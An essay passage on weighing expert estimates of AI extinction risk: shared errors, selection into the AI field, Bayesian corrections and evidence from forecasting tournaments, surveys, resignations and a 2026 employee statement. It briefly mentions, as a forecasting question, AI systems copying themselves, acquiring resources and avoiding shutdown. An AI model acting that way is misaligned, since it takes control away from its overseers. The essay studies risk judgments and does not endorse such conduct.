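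An episode from 2026 shows how hard it is to tell how much one colleague's opinion has shaped another's. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal, announced that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety, and then set up an institute for mathematicians who want to work on it. As Gowers (2026) explains in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Tsimerman asked him to join its advisory panel. Gowers was less worried than Tsimerman, but he accepted because he didn't know how worried he ought to be, and the invitation prompted him to think the question through. Since the invitation gave him a question to consider rather than an answer, a high estimate that Gowers reached after doing his own thinking should count as largely separate from Tsimerman's, with some discount in case Tsimerman also influenced which arguments he read first.

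The other episode began when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that executives and senior researchers sound calmer in the press than they do in private. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), published two days later, collects warnings from nine experts and credits Coxon with prompting staff at Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI to speak out. A burst of warnings like this can contain less new evidence than it seems to. If those people had been worried for years, Coxon affected only when they spoke, and their opinions are as independent as they were before. If his posts persuaded some of them, those people are partly repeating him. One could find out by asking each of them what they would have said a month earlier.

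### Two camps after eight weeks

If low estimates came mainly from not knowing the arguments, they should rise when people study those arguments. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg and Karger, 2025, in *Risk Analysis*) describes a relevant project that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. It was an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The organisers recruited 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two experts in the field) and 11 experts concerned about AI. For eight weeks they read, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

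| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned experts | 25% | 20% |

These are probabilities of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, which the project defined as extinction or a near-total collapse lasting at least a million years. A takeover that left most people alive would not count. The concerned group's odds were about 330 times the sceptics' at the start and about 210 times at the end. Some of that small change came from events outside the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

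Both groups could summarise the other side's arguments well, and the sceptics still put the risk at about one in 800 after studying the arguments for 80 hours. This counts against Field's suggestion that scepticism may stem more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement. A near-certain pessimist should give an estimate like the sceptics' much more weight than one from a survey respondent who has barely thought about the question. But most of these sceptics were professional generalists, and AI researchers might respond differently to the same reading.

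The organisers also asked which events before 2030 would bring the groups closer together. One of the best candidates was whether independent evaluators would find that AI systems can copy themselves, get resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap of 22.7 percentage points by only 1.2, so little of the disagreement was about the next few years. When the question covered the next thousand years and a wider range of bad outcomes, such as a large fall in population or in well-being, the medians were much closer, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned.

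This looks like a difference in *priors*, the probabilities people assign before considering the particular evidence. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, which makes human extinction within decades improbable. The concerned started from the observation that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, as large mammals did on most continents after humans appeared. They were also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with several steps. If each camp shares a starting point, it has the same weakness as the chicken-sexers. If "the world usually changes slowly" is a bad guide to AI, it misleads all 11 sceptics, and 80 hours of careful work may not help.

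The existence of two camps is not evidence for this, because the organisers picked people who disagreed. Better evidence is that members of each camp gave similar reasons, which were about how to predict anything, not only AI. Stable disagreement could also have other causes, such as loyalty to friends or reluctance to back down in front of an opponent.

In both of the project's groups, one of the most informative things a participant could learn by 2030 was whether their peers had changed their minds about the risk. The organisers thought this was most likely because people treat a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of new evidence. That is sensible, but it means that members of a camp may change their estimates together. If 50 people in one camp lower their estimates in 2029, the pessimist should find out how many of them did so for reasons other than each other's changes of mind.

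### What forecasters got wrong about AI progress

Forecasts of AI progress come closest to measuring shared *error*, because some of them can already be checked. The 89 experts on various risks and 80 superforecasters in the 2022 tournament finished their forecasts a month before ChatGPT was released. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares their forecasts on 38 questions with what happened. Four of these questions were about how well AI would do on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

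| AI result | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups missed in the same direction every time. If the four results were unrelated, someone who accepted the experts' figures would have given them a joint chance of about 1 in 500. But they were related, since faster progress in language models would raise every score. If the Olympiad result guaranteed the other three, the joint chance would be as high as 8.6%. The true figure lies between these two, so the results amount to one fairly large surprise rather than four separate ones. But most of the participants erred in the same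 direction, as we would expect if they shared a source of error.

AI researchers seem to have made the same mistake. Grace and colleagues asked them in surveys when machines will have an even chance of outperforming people at every task. The answer was 2060 in 2022, 2047 a year later, and 2042 in December 2024. People who have already allowed for everything they know should be as likely to move the date later as earlier. Two shifts in the same direction prove little, but the first moved the date 13 years earlier in a single year.

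Private errors mattered in the tournament as well. The median of many forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, so the participants did not make identical mistakes, and ρ was below 1. The median still did not clearly beat a simple rule that extended the recent trend.

The experts' record on AI progress doesn't show how far off their estimates of catastrophic risk are, or even in which direction, because their errors varied by subject. Participants in the same tournament underestimated progress on AI benchmarks but were far too optimistic about climate technology. Experts expected machines to be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, sixty times the actual figure of 0.01 million.

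The speed of AI progress is also only one factor in the risk. In a follow-up question, the superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 0.2%, and at 1% if AGI or something equally transformative arrives by 2070. Underestimating the speed of AI progress could therefore have made their estimates more than four times too low. This is a serious error for anyone who relied on the 0.2%, but correcting it raises the estimate only to 1%, still far below 95%.

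Forecasters' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of any of the long-term risks. The accuracy scores cover questions about nuclear weapons and hydrogen as well as AI, so they are an imperfect measure of who understands AI. But they do not support the idea that low estimates come from bad forecasters.

### Pessimists who know each other

Social ties among people worried about AI risk are better documented than those among optimists. The organisers of the adversarial collaboration found their concerned experts through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and through the effective altruism movement. In the 2022 tournament, 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. AI risk is a popular topic in that movement, so many of the experts had probably heard the same arguments from the same people.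 Optimists may have equally close ties that nobody has asked about.

In the Nordic survey that Omni summarised, the three highest estimates out of 50 came from three mathematics professors at Chalmers. If they were the only participants from their department, and colleagues' opinions were unrelated, they would have a 1 in 19,600 chance of taking the top three places. That figure overstates the evidence against coincidence, because a reader would have been just as struck by three philosophers from Oslo, and more than three people from the department may have taken part. But coincidence is still not a very good explanation. The professors might have persuaded one another or read the same things, or the newspaper might have approached them because they were known to be worried. If the correlation between their errors were 0.5, their three estimates would carry as much weight as one and a half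 independent ones.

Olle Häggström, a professor of mathematical statistics in the same department, is a well-known source of such views and has warned about AI for years. In a lecture at a symposium in Lund, he called the handling of AI the greatest and most urgent question facing humanity (Häggström, 2025, *AI är mänsklighetens största ödesfråga*). Omni does not name the three professors, so it is unclear whether he is one of them or influenced them. In any case, his influence at Chalmers has limits. Moa Johansson, who works on AI and data science there, co-wrote a newspaper article that accused him of scaremongering.

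## Working out what selection does to an estimate

Even if AI researchers formed their estimates independently, those estimates could still mislead the pessimist, because optimists may be more likely to enter the field. When researchers share an error of unknown direction, she needs to hear from people with other teachers and methods. But she can usually guess the direction of a selection effect, and if she also knows how strong it is, she can correct for it without hearing from anyone new.

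### A field of 250 from a class of 1,000

Suppose 1,000 graduates are all able enough to work on AI, and each judges the danger independently. Half are optimists, who give low estimates of the risk. The other half are worried, and their estimates are high enough that even the pessimist would count them as evidence of danger. 40% of the optimists and 10% of the worried go into capabilities work.

| | Optimists | Worried | Share of optimists |
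|---|---|---|---|
| All graduates | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| Joined the field | 200 | 50 | 80% |
| Stayed away | 300 | 450 | 40% |

An evenly divided class has produced a field in which four people in five are optimists, though nobody has changed her mind or copied anyone. Dividing each group by its entry rate recovers the original balance. The 200 optimists came from 200 ÷ 0.4 = 500 graduates, and the 50 worried members from 50 ÷ 0.1 = 500. In odds, the field has four optimists to every worried member, and dividing by 4, because optimists were four times as likely to join, gives the original 1 to 1. Only the ratio of the entry rates matters here, so rates of 4% and 1% would also give a field with 80% optimists.

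The people outside the field are a selected group too. Only 40% of them are optimists, so the gap between insiders and outsiders is 40 percentage points, although the field is only 30 points away from the whole class. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* makes a similar point about forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive. Researchers who worked on AGI expected it about two decades earlier than other AI researchers did. AI Impacts treats that gap as a likely upper limit on the selection effect, and thinks that most of the distortion lies in the smaller group. It also admits that the AGI researchers may simply have known more. (They were optimistic about dates, of course, which is not the same as being optimistic about danger.)

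When people sort themselves into groups by opinion, this doesn't bias an estimate if pollsters hear from all the groups equally. A poll of all 1,000 graduates would find that half are optimists. But pollsters rarely hear from all the groups equally. Of the AI timeline surveys that AI Impacts had recorded, 80% were aimed at people in AI or AGI research.

A bigger field would be no better. If a million graduates made the same choices, 250,000 would join and 80% of them would be optimists. Meng, in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for errors of this kind:

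error = correlation × √[(1 − f) ÷ f] × spread

The correlation is between holding the opinion and being in the sample, f is the share of the population in the sample, and the spread is the standard deviation of the opinion across the whole population. For the graduates, this gives 0.35 × 1.73 × 0.5 = 0.30, which is the error of 30 percentage points. The 250 members of the field are therefore about as good a guide to what the class thinks as three graduates picked at random, who would typically miss the true share by a similar amount.

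Much weaker selection can make an estimate similarly inaccurate when the population is large. Meng estimates that in one survey before the 2016 US election, the correlation between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it was only about −0.005. With a correlation that size, answers from 2.3 million voters would be no more accurate than those from about 400 people chosen at random. He adds that nobody can work out the correlation from the sample alone, since everyone in it responded. Similarly, the pessimist can't learn the entry rates by studying the 250 people who joined.

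### What one opinion from the field is worth

The pessimist needs a link between graduates' opinions and whether AI is safe. Suppose 60% of able people are optimists if AI is safe and 40% if it is dangerous. A benign opinion from a random graduate then has a likelihood ratio of 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5 for safety, the figure she has been using. A worried opinion has the same ratio for danger. The entry rates of 40% and 10% apply whether AI is safe or dangerous.

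| | If AI is safe | If AI is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Optimists among the 1,000 | 600 | 400 |
| Worried among the 1,000 | 400 | 600 |
| Optimists who join (40%) | 240 | 160 |
| Worried who join (10%) | 40 | 60 |
| Size of the field | 280 | 220 |
| Optimists' share of the field | 85.7% | 72.7% |
| Worried share of the field | 14.3% | 27.3% |

A benign opinion from a random member of the field has a ratio of 85.7 ÷ 72.7, or 1.18. The pessimist would expect to hear such an opinion from most members even if AI were dangerous, so it lowers her estimate from 95% to only 94.2%, while a random graduate's would have lowered it to 92.7%. About two and a half benign opinions from inside the field equal one from a random graduate.

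A worried member's opinion is evidence for danger, with a likelihood ratio of 27.3 ÷ 14.3, or 1.91. Selection makes it stronger evidence than the same opinion from a random graduate, because worried people are rare in the field and would be rarer still if AI were safe. The member's opinion would raise the pessimist's estimate to 97.3%, and the graduate's would raise it to 96.6%.

These ratios matter a great deal when she hears from everyone in the field. The graduates formed their judgments independently, so she can multiply their ratios. If she gave each of the 250 opinions a ratio of 1.5, the 150 extra optimists would produce a combined ratio of more than 10^26 in favor of safety. With the corrected ratios, the 200 benign opinions and 50 worried ones nearly cancel, and the combined ratio is about 1.7, which makes sense for a class that was evenly divided. The field's 80% share of optimists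 is between the 85.7% she would expect if AI is safe and the 72.7% she would expect if it is dangerous, and is slightly closer to the former.

The same correction applies to her allies. If the entry rates for *safety* research are reversed, at 10% for optimists and 40% for the worried, a worried safety researcher's opinion has a ratio of only 1.18, and an optimistic safety researcher's has a ratio of 1.91.

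### The people who stayed away

The field ratios are right if the pessimist knows nothing about the people who could have joined. If she knows how many there were, the ones who stayed away are evidence as well. Each graduate does one of the following:

| | If AI is safe | If AI is dangerous | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joins as an optimist | 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% | 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% | 1.5 for safety |
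| Joins while worried | 0.4 × 0.1 = 4% | 0.6 × 0.1 = 6% | 1.5 for danger |
| Stays away | 72% | 78% | 1.08 for danger |

Each joiner's opinion is back at its full ratio of 1.5 because joining is itself evidence. A graduate has a 28% chance of joining if AI is safe and a 22% chance if it is dangerous, a ratio of 1.27 for safety. A benign opinion from someone already in the field has a ratio of 1.18 for safety, and multiplying the two gives 1.5. A worried opinion from someone in the field has a ratio of 1.91 for danger, but joining still favors safety, so dividing 1.91 by 1.27 gives 1.5 for danger.

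Suppose the pessimist had ten able classmates. Two joined the field and tell her they are optimists. The other eight went elsewhere, and she has lost touch with them. The two opinions have a combined ratio of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 for safety, and the eight absences, at 1.08 each, have a combined ratio of about 1.9 for danger. The net ratio is about 1.19 for safety, which lowers her estimate to 94.1%. If she left out the eight, it would fall to 89.4%. She would do better to find the eight and ask them, because each answer would then have a ratio of 1.5 for either safety or danger.

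People often forget the missing cases. López-Pérez, Pintér and Sánchez-Mangas (2022), in *Some conditions (not) affecting selection neglect*, tested this with 186 students in Valencia. Each student had a virtual urn of 100 balls, of which 10, 40 or 60 were red. In each of ten rounds, the computer drew five balls. It showed the student every red ball but each blue ball with only a 10% chance, so an urn with 40 red balls would look about 87% red. Students who knew this rule guessed that 60 balls were red in 31% of cases, close to the one-third that would be right on average. Those who knew only that they weren't seeing every ball guessed 60 in 53% of cases, hardly less than the 57% among students who had no warning. They were also just as confident as the students who knew the rule.

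People can know how the evidence they see was selected and still fail to correct for it. *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke 2020) describes an experiment in which participants estimated the average of several numbers. They knew that the computer was holding back some of the numbers that conflicted with their first guess, but many averaged only the numbers on the screen. A reminder to think about the missing numbers cut the error by about half.

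A pessimist who says that optimists are more likely to join the field is like the students who knew only that some balls were hidden. She has a reason to be cautious about the estimates but not enough information to correct them. Her problem is also harder than theirs, because a graduate who didn't join the field may be an optimist who preferred medicine, whereas the students who knew the rule could work out that every missing ball was blue.

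### Learning on the job, and incentives

A field can become 80% optimists without selection. Suppose 25% of each group joins, so the field starts with 125 optimists and 125 worried members. If 75 of the worried members later become optimists, the field again has 200 optimists and 50 worried members.

The researchers may have changed their minds because they learned something, as someone might who spends three years training AI systems and finds them easier to control than she had feared. Or their incentives may have influenced them, since people with a good salary, company shares and admired colleagues have reasons to want to believe that their work is harmless. Incentives can also stop people from *saying* that they are worried, but the question here is what they come to believe.

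A pessimist would distinguish learning from incentives by asking whether worried researchers would have changed their minds even if AI were dangerous. Suppose optimists are 60% of those who join the field if AI is safe, and 40% if it is dangerous. Suppose also that people learn from the work, which reassures 60% of worried joiners if AI is safe but only 20% if it is dangerous. Optimists then make up 60% + 0.6 × 40% = 84% of the field if AI is safe, and 40% + 0.2 × 60% = 52% if it is dangerous. If incentives instead reassure 60% of worried joiners whether or not AI is safe, optimists make up 84% of the field if it is safe and 76% if it is dangerous.

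| What produced the 80% | Benign opinion, ratio for safety | Worried opinion, ratio for danger |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | 1.18 | 1.91 |
| Learning | 1.62 | 3.00 |
| Incentives | 1.11 | 1.50 |

If researchers learn from the work, a benign opinion from inside the field is better evidence than one from a random graduate, and a pessimist would be wrong to discount it for selection. A researcher who is still worried after years in the field would also deserve a good deal of attention. If incentives produce the field's optimism, it is close to worthless as evidence. All three processes could operate at once, and, as with Field's safety researchers, a single survey can't distinguish them.

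The same calculation covers people who leave the field, because its "entry rate" is really the probability that someone is in the field on the day of the survey. If 40% of each group joins and three-quarters of the worried later quit, 200 optimists and 50 worried people remain, and the benign ratio is again 1.18.

### Opinions recorded before entry

Economists have argued for decades about a similar problem in their own profession. Economics students behave more selfishly than others in some experiments, which might be because selfish people choose economics or because economics courses make them selfish. Frey, Pommerehne and Gygi, in *Economics indoctrination or selection*, point out that both explanations fit the finding, and suggest comparing beginners with advanced students. Ifcher and Zarghamee describe a better design, which measures the same people twice. Differences between economics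 students and others at the start are evidence of selection. Any later change in the economics students that the others don't share is evidence that the training affected them.

Comparing students across subjects matters because people change during their studies anyway. Frey and Meier (2003) found that economics students became somewhat less willing to contribute money as they went through university, but medical and veterinary students changed more. Economics courses are therefore a poor explanation for the change. Frey and Meier attribute the greater selfishness of business students to self-selection.

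Risk estimates are beliefs, and a study's answer may depend on whether it measures beliefs or preferences. *Economics students* (Espín, Correa and Ruiz-Villaverde, 2021) reports that economics students were already more self-interested than other students in their first year, but only the senior economics students were more likely than others to believe that higher unemployment benefits make people unwilling to work. Selection seems to explain the difference in preferences, and teaching the difference in beliefs. However, the study compared first-year students with a different group of senior students, so those who disagreed with the teaching may have dropped out. *Does studying economics make you selfish?* (Girardi, Mamunuru and colleagues, 2024) compared changes over time across four microeconomics courses and found no discernible effect on self-interest or on beliefs about how selfish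 other people are. This design is better suited to separating selection from teaching, but a single course is a much smaller influence than a career.

Bardi, Buchanan and colleagues followed police recruits, students of psychology and business, and Polish migrants to Britain in *Value Stability and Change during Self-Chosen Life Transitions*. In all three studies, people's values suited their new situation from early on, which suggests selection. Values changed afterwards mostly among the migrants, whose daily lives had changed the most. A graduate who moves across the world to join an AI company, and finds most of her friends there, may be more like the migrants than like someone who starts a new course. But the first measurement in each study came shortly after the change, so a very quick conversion would look like selection.

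To separate selection from learning and incentives in AI, someone could ask a large group of computer science students for their risk estimates before they look for jobs, then ask all of them again every year, wherever they go. If selection produces the optimism, those who later join AI companies will have given lower estimates than the others from the start. If learning or incentives produce it, the estimates of people who started with the same one will diverge depending on the jobs they took.

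This would not distinguish learning from incentives, since both take effect after people join. It would help to know when their estimates change. If a new employee's estimate falls when she signs the contract, before she has seen anything inside the company, the change can't come from what she learned on the job. If her estimate goes back up after she leaves and sells her shares, that also points to incentives. Following people who have the same access to the systems but no stake in them, such as outside evaluators, would help too. If they become as reassured as the staff do, learning is the better explanation.

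### When the correction fails

Dividing by the entry rates is easy, but the pessimist rarely knows them. In *Anatomy of the Selection Problem*, Manski (1988) shows what can still be concluded without any assumption about the selection, using the same worst-case reasoning that applies to people who don't answer a survey. In his example, researchers interviewed 106 homeless men in Minneapolis and found only 64 of them six months later. Of those 64, 21 had homes, so the share for all 106 lies between 20%, if none of the missing men had homes, and 59%, if all of them did.

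Suppose the pessimist knows only that a quarter of the graduates joined and that 80% of the joiners are optimists. The 750 who stayed away could all be worried or all be optimists, so the original share of optimists could be anywhere from 20% to 95%. If she assumes that optimists are at least as likely to join as worried graduates, the upper limit falls to 80%. To narrow the range further, she needs some idea of how much more likely optimists are to join.

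| Optimists' entry rate ÷ worried entry rate | Original share of optimists | Benign opinion, ratio for safety | Worried opinion, ratio for danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 67% | 1.31 | 1.71 |
| 4 | 50% | 1.18 | 1.91 |
| 8 | 33% | 1.10 | 2.05 |
| 16 | 20% | 1.05 | 2.14 |

In the top row, belief is unrelated to whether someone enters the field. Perhaps graduates take up capabilities work because it pays well or because they enjoy the mathematics, and the optimists among them do so no more often than the worried. Then the field is a fair sample of the class, and a benign opinion keeps its full ratio of 1.5. A pessimist who divided by four anyway would conclude that a class with 80% optimists was evenly split, discarding real evidence against her own view.

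But selection by pay or interest is harmless only if these motives are unrelated to opinions about the danger. A person who is optimistic about technology might find AI more interesting and also think it safer. She would be more likely both to join and to give a low estimate, even if she never thought about the risk when choosing her career. The calculation depends on how often each group joins, whatever the reason.

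The model also assumes that the entry rates are the same whether AI is safe or dangerous, which could easily be wrong. If AI is dangerous, worried graduates may have better reasons for their worry and be more reluctant to join. Suppose that 5% of them join in that case, instead of 10%. The field would then have 160 optimists and 30 worried members, or 84.2% optimists, compared with 85.7% if AI is safe. A benign opinion from the field would have a likelihood ratio of 1.02, which is practically no evidence.

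The correction is also sensitive to chance when few worried graduates join the field. Each one who joins represents ten in the class, so if seven fewer happened to join, the pessimist would conclude that the class had 70 fewer. The lower the entry rate, the more the result depends on a few people. When a group's entry rate is zero, its size can't be recovered from the field's answers at all. If nobody who puts the risk at 95% or more takes up capabilities work, the field will contain no such people whether the class had five of them or five hundred.

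## Checking who joins, who leaves and who speaks

No published study seems to have measured how much more likely optimists are than worried people to join the field. Worried researchers may also be quicker to leave, and those who stay may keep quiet. The evidence on all three possibilities is indirect, and some of it points the opposite way from what she might expect.

### Insiders and outsiders

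The best-known evidence of selection comes from AI Impacts, which found that AGI researchers predicted human-level AI about two decades earlier than other AI researchers did. The data are thin, drawn from a collection of public predictions with only 13 statements by AGI researchers since 2000 and 16 by other AI researchers. The collection also had six from futurists, whose dates were slightly earlier still. Futurists don't build AI systems, so people can evidently predict such early dates without inside knowledge, though enthusiasm for technology may have drawn futurists to their occupation too.

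AI researchers in general have since moved their forecasts for human-level AI much earlier, closer to those of the people who had expected it early. This fits fairly well with the other explanation, that AGI researchers knew more.

A bigger problem is that a forecast of when AGI will arrive is not an estimate of its risk. Someone who expects AGI in ten years thinks there is little time to make it safe. The superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament thought extinction more likely if AGI arrives early. If people take up AI because they expect AGI soon, the field could fill with people who are optimistic about progress and more worried than average about the danger.

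A direct test would compare AI researchers' risk estimates with those of equally able people who chose other careers. The same tournament comes closest. Its superforecasters, few of whom presumably worked on AI, gave a much lower estimate than the AI experts. If the field attracted mainly optimists, the outsiders should have been more worried. But the comparison is imperfect, because many of the experts had ties to effective altruism, and superforecasters may give low estimates for any upheaval.

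People who suspect selection in AI often compare the field with philosophy of religion. In the 2009 PhilPapers survey, which David Bourget and David Chalmers ran, about 72% of specialists in philosophy of religion accepted or leaned towards theism, compared with about 15% of philosophers overall. The odds of being a theist were about 2.6 to 1 among the specialists and 0.17 to 1 among all philosophers. If selection explains the whole difference, theists must be about 15 times as likely as other philosophers to specialise in philosophy of religion.

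The survey can't show whether the specialists came to believe before or after they took up the subject. Most of them probably believed first, since people usually acquire a religion long before they study the arguments for it. But the specialists also know those arguments best, so an atheist who attributes the majority of believers among them to selection should at least consider that they might have learned something.

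Philosophers of religion show that an academic field can be heavily selected, but they are not much like capabilities researchers. Belief in God makes the philosophy of religion seem more important, but believing that AI is safe doesn't do the same for AI, which a person may consider the most important subject in the world because it is dangerous. AI *safety* researchers are more like the philosophers, since much of their subject would lose its point if the danger weren't real.

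The survey of December 2024 also makes a ratio as high as 15 hard to believe. Slightly less than half of the researchers put the risk below 10%. If people with estimates that low were 15 times as likely to enter the field as everyone else, about 94% of those who could have entered would have to put the risk at 10% or more. With a ratio of 4 that share would be 81%, and with a ratio of 2 it would be 68%. Nobody has asked these people for their estimates, but the superforecasters' answers give no reason to expect that nearly all of them would put the risk that high.

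### Joining because of the danger

Some people helped found frontier companies because they were worried about AI. According to Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, Elon Musk and Sam Altman co-founded OpenAI in 2015 partly in response to Google's purchase of DeepMind, which they considered dangerous corporate control of AI. Dario Amodei later left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic as a more safety-focused company. Scribner (2026) reports in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that Amodei has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10% to 25% and that Musk's estimate is around 20%.

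Founders' accounts of their motives need some caution, because a reputation for being careful also attracts staff and customers. The accounts also differ. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* gives the debate about catastrophic risk as one reason people left OpenAI to create Anthropic, while WSFL's *AI safety shake-up* mentions concerns about governance, which a person could have without fearing extinction.

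Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, is a clearer example of a worried person in capabilities work. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* reports that he worked for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the stage that gives a model its basic knowledge. His resignation post, translated in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, gives two explanations for why people build something they fear. He wrote that many people at OpenAI haven't really taken in what is at stake, while those at Anthropic understand the risks well but believe that nobody else will act responsibly, so they have to get there first.

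Fear gives people who accept that second argument a reason to join. In the earlier class of 1,000 graduates, half were worried, and 10% of the worried joined the field, compared with 40% of the optimists. Suppose a quarter of the worried graduates accept the argument and join at the optimists' rate. Then 17.5% of all worried graduates join, and optimists make up 70% of the field instead of 80%. A benign opinion from the field now has a likelihood ratio of 1.28, compared with 1.18 in the original example and 1.5 without any selection.

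This effect probably varies in strength by company. The blogger thezvi, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, finds a much greater sense of responsibility among Anthropic's technical staff than at other companies, though he adds that much of Anthropic doesn't share it. A survey that pooled the companies could therefore hide opposite kinds of selection.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* concludes that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often disagree greatly about risk. Language models wrote most of the review's first draft and people then checked it, so it is better treated as a summary of others' impressions than as a measurement. But if it is right, companies can't be selecting very strongly for a single opinion when they hire.

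### What 1,134 signatures imply

On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list of signers that day, which had 1,134 entries, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. A day later, the total had passed 1,200, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

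Many of the signers can't be safety specialists. Mint's columnist asked the business intelligence firm Glass.ai to count the full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Among more than 11,000 employees, it found 373, of whom 119 were at Anthropic. Anthropic objects that 119 is far too low, but the true number would have to be more than four times as high for all 533 Anthropic signers to be safety staff. Several signers list pretraining at OpenAI as their job. One of them, David Clyde, commented that he feels "quite afraid" of every path he sees that doesn't include a negotiated slowdown soon.

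So some people who work on capabilities are worried, but we can't infer from their signatures how high they think the risk is. The signers want the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they don't call for a stop or a pause. Someone could want such tools whether she puts the risk at 2% or at 50%, just as people buy fire extinguishers even when they think a fire is very unlikely.

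The signers' comments vary widely. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic doesn't think the present pace is dangerous yet. Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research at Meta, thinks deliberate pacing may never be necessary. Michael Tontchev, an engineer at Meta, expects superhuman AI within three to ten years and thinks people would lose to a rogue superintelligence. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wants the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advance. Even Altman, a leading proponent of faster development, says in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that companies may have to pace development to give society time to adapt.

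It is just as hard to infer anything from the people who didn't sign. If Glass.ai's total is roughly right, about nine in ten employees of these labs had not signed on the first day. Some may think the danger is tiny, while others may not have seen the statement or may have thought it too weak. Someone who is almost certain of disaster might well refuse to sign a request for tools that governments would use only if they later decided to.

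*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, by thezvi, reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. Signing it therefore probably took less courage than most public warnings, but 267 of the first 1,134 signers still withheld their names.

The signatures are good evidence against the idea that almost everyone at the frontier companies considers the danger negligible, but they barely help in judging whether a typical signer would put the risk at 3% or 30%.

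### Who leaves

Coxon was one of the July signers. A survey of Anthropic's staff that month could have included his opinion, but one in October could not have. If worried people leave at a higher rate than others, the remaining staff will look calmer each year even if nobody changes their mind.

A modest difference between the rates at which worried and unworried employees leave can substantially change a company's mix of views within a few years. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, of whom 200 are worried, and each year 20% of the worried and 5% of the others leave. If the company hires nobody, the worried fall from 20% of its staff to 17% after one year and 13% after three. A few famous resignations would hardly change the mix at a company of this size, so the pessimist should care more about the two leaving rates, which no company seems to publish.

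These rates would be hard to estimate from the news. In February 2026, Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned with a letter that described the world as "in peril". WSFL reports his resignation together with that of Zoë Hitzig, who left OpenAI over its advertising plans. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in protest at its safety culture, but thezvi describes him as not very worried about existential risk. Counting all three as people with high risk estimates would exaggerate the effect of departures on surveys. Thezvi also reports that OpenAI fired three safety researchers the same week, so not everyone who leaves has chosen to.

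Many people who leave a company stay in the field. When Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI, their departure probably lowered the average level of worry among its staff, but it did not change the average across all the companies. Coxon had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic before he gave up on both. Departures therefore bias a survey of one company more than a survey of the whole industry, which loses only the people who leave frontier work altogether.

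Money may keep worried people in their jobs for a time. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Coxon spent only four months at Anthropic and left two months before he would have received his first shares. Other researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years and had presumably received theirs. If staff often wait for their shares, some current employees will already be worried enough to leave, and a survey would record their views before they go.

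Coxon gave up money by leaving early, which is good evidence that he was sincere. It is not evidence that he is right about the risk, since people also make sacrifices for false beliefs. He still has shares in OpenAI, so he could lose money if his warnings hurt the industry. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of competitors, but that he feared what the race would make companies do later. The pessimist therefore shouldn't count his resignation as evidence of a particular failure at Anthropic.

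Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests its safety methods, stayed at the company. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic has no plan yet. The Los Angeles Times reports that he puts the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%. Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, has said he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risk, according to SMARTmania.

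If Hubinger and Nanda are typical, a frightened safety researcher has a reason to stay that a frightened pretraining researcher lacks. Departures would then make the remaining capabilities staff look calmer but hardly affect how safety staff look, so comparing the two groups would exaggerate how much their views differed when they were hired. This is plausible, but the evidence so far comes from only a handful of people.

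### Who speaks

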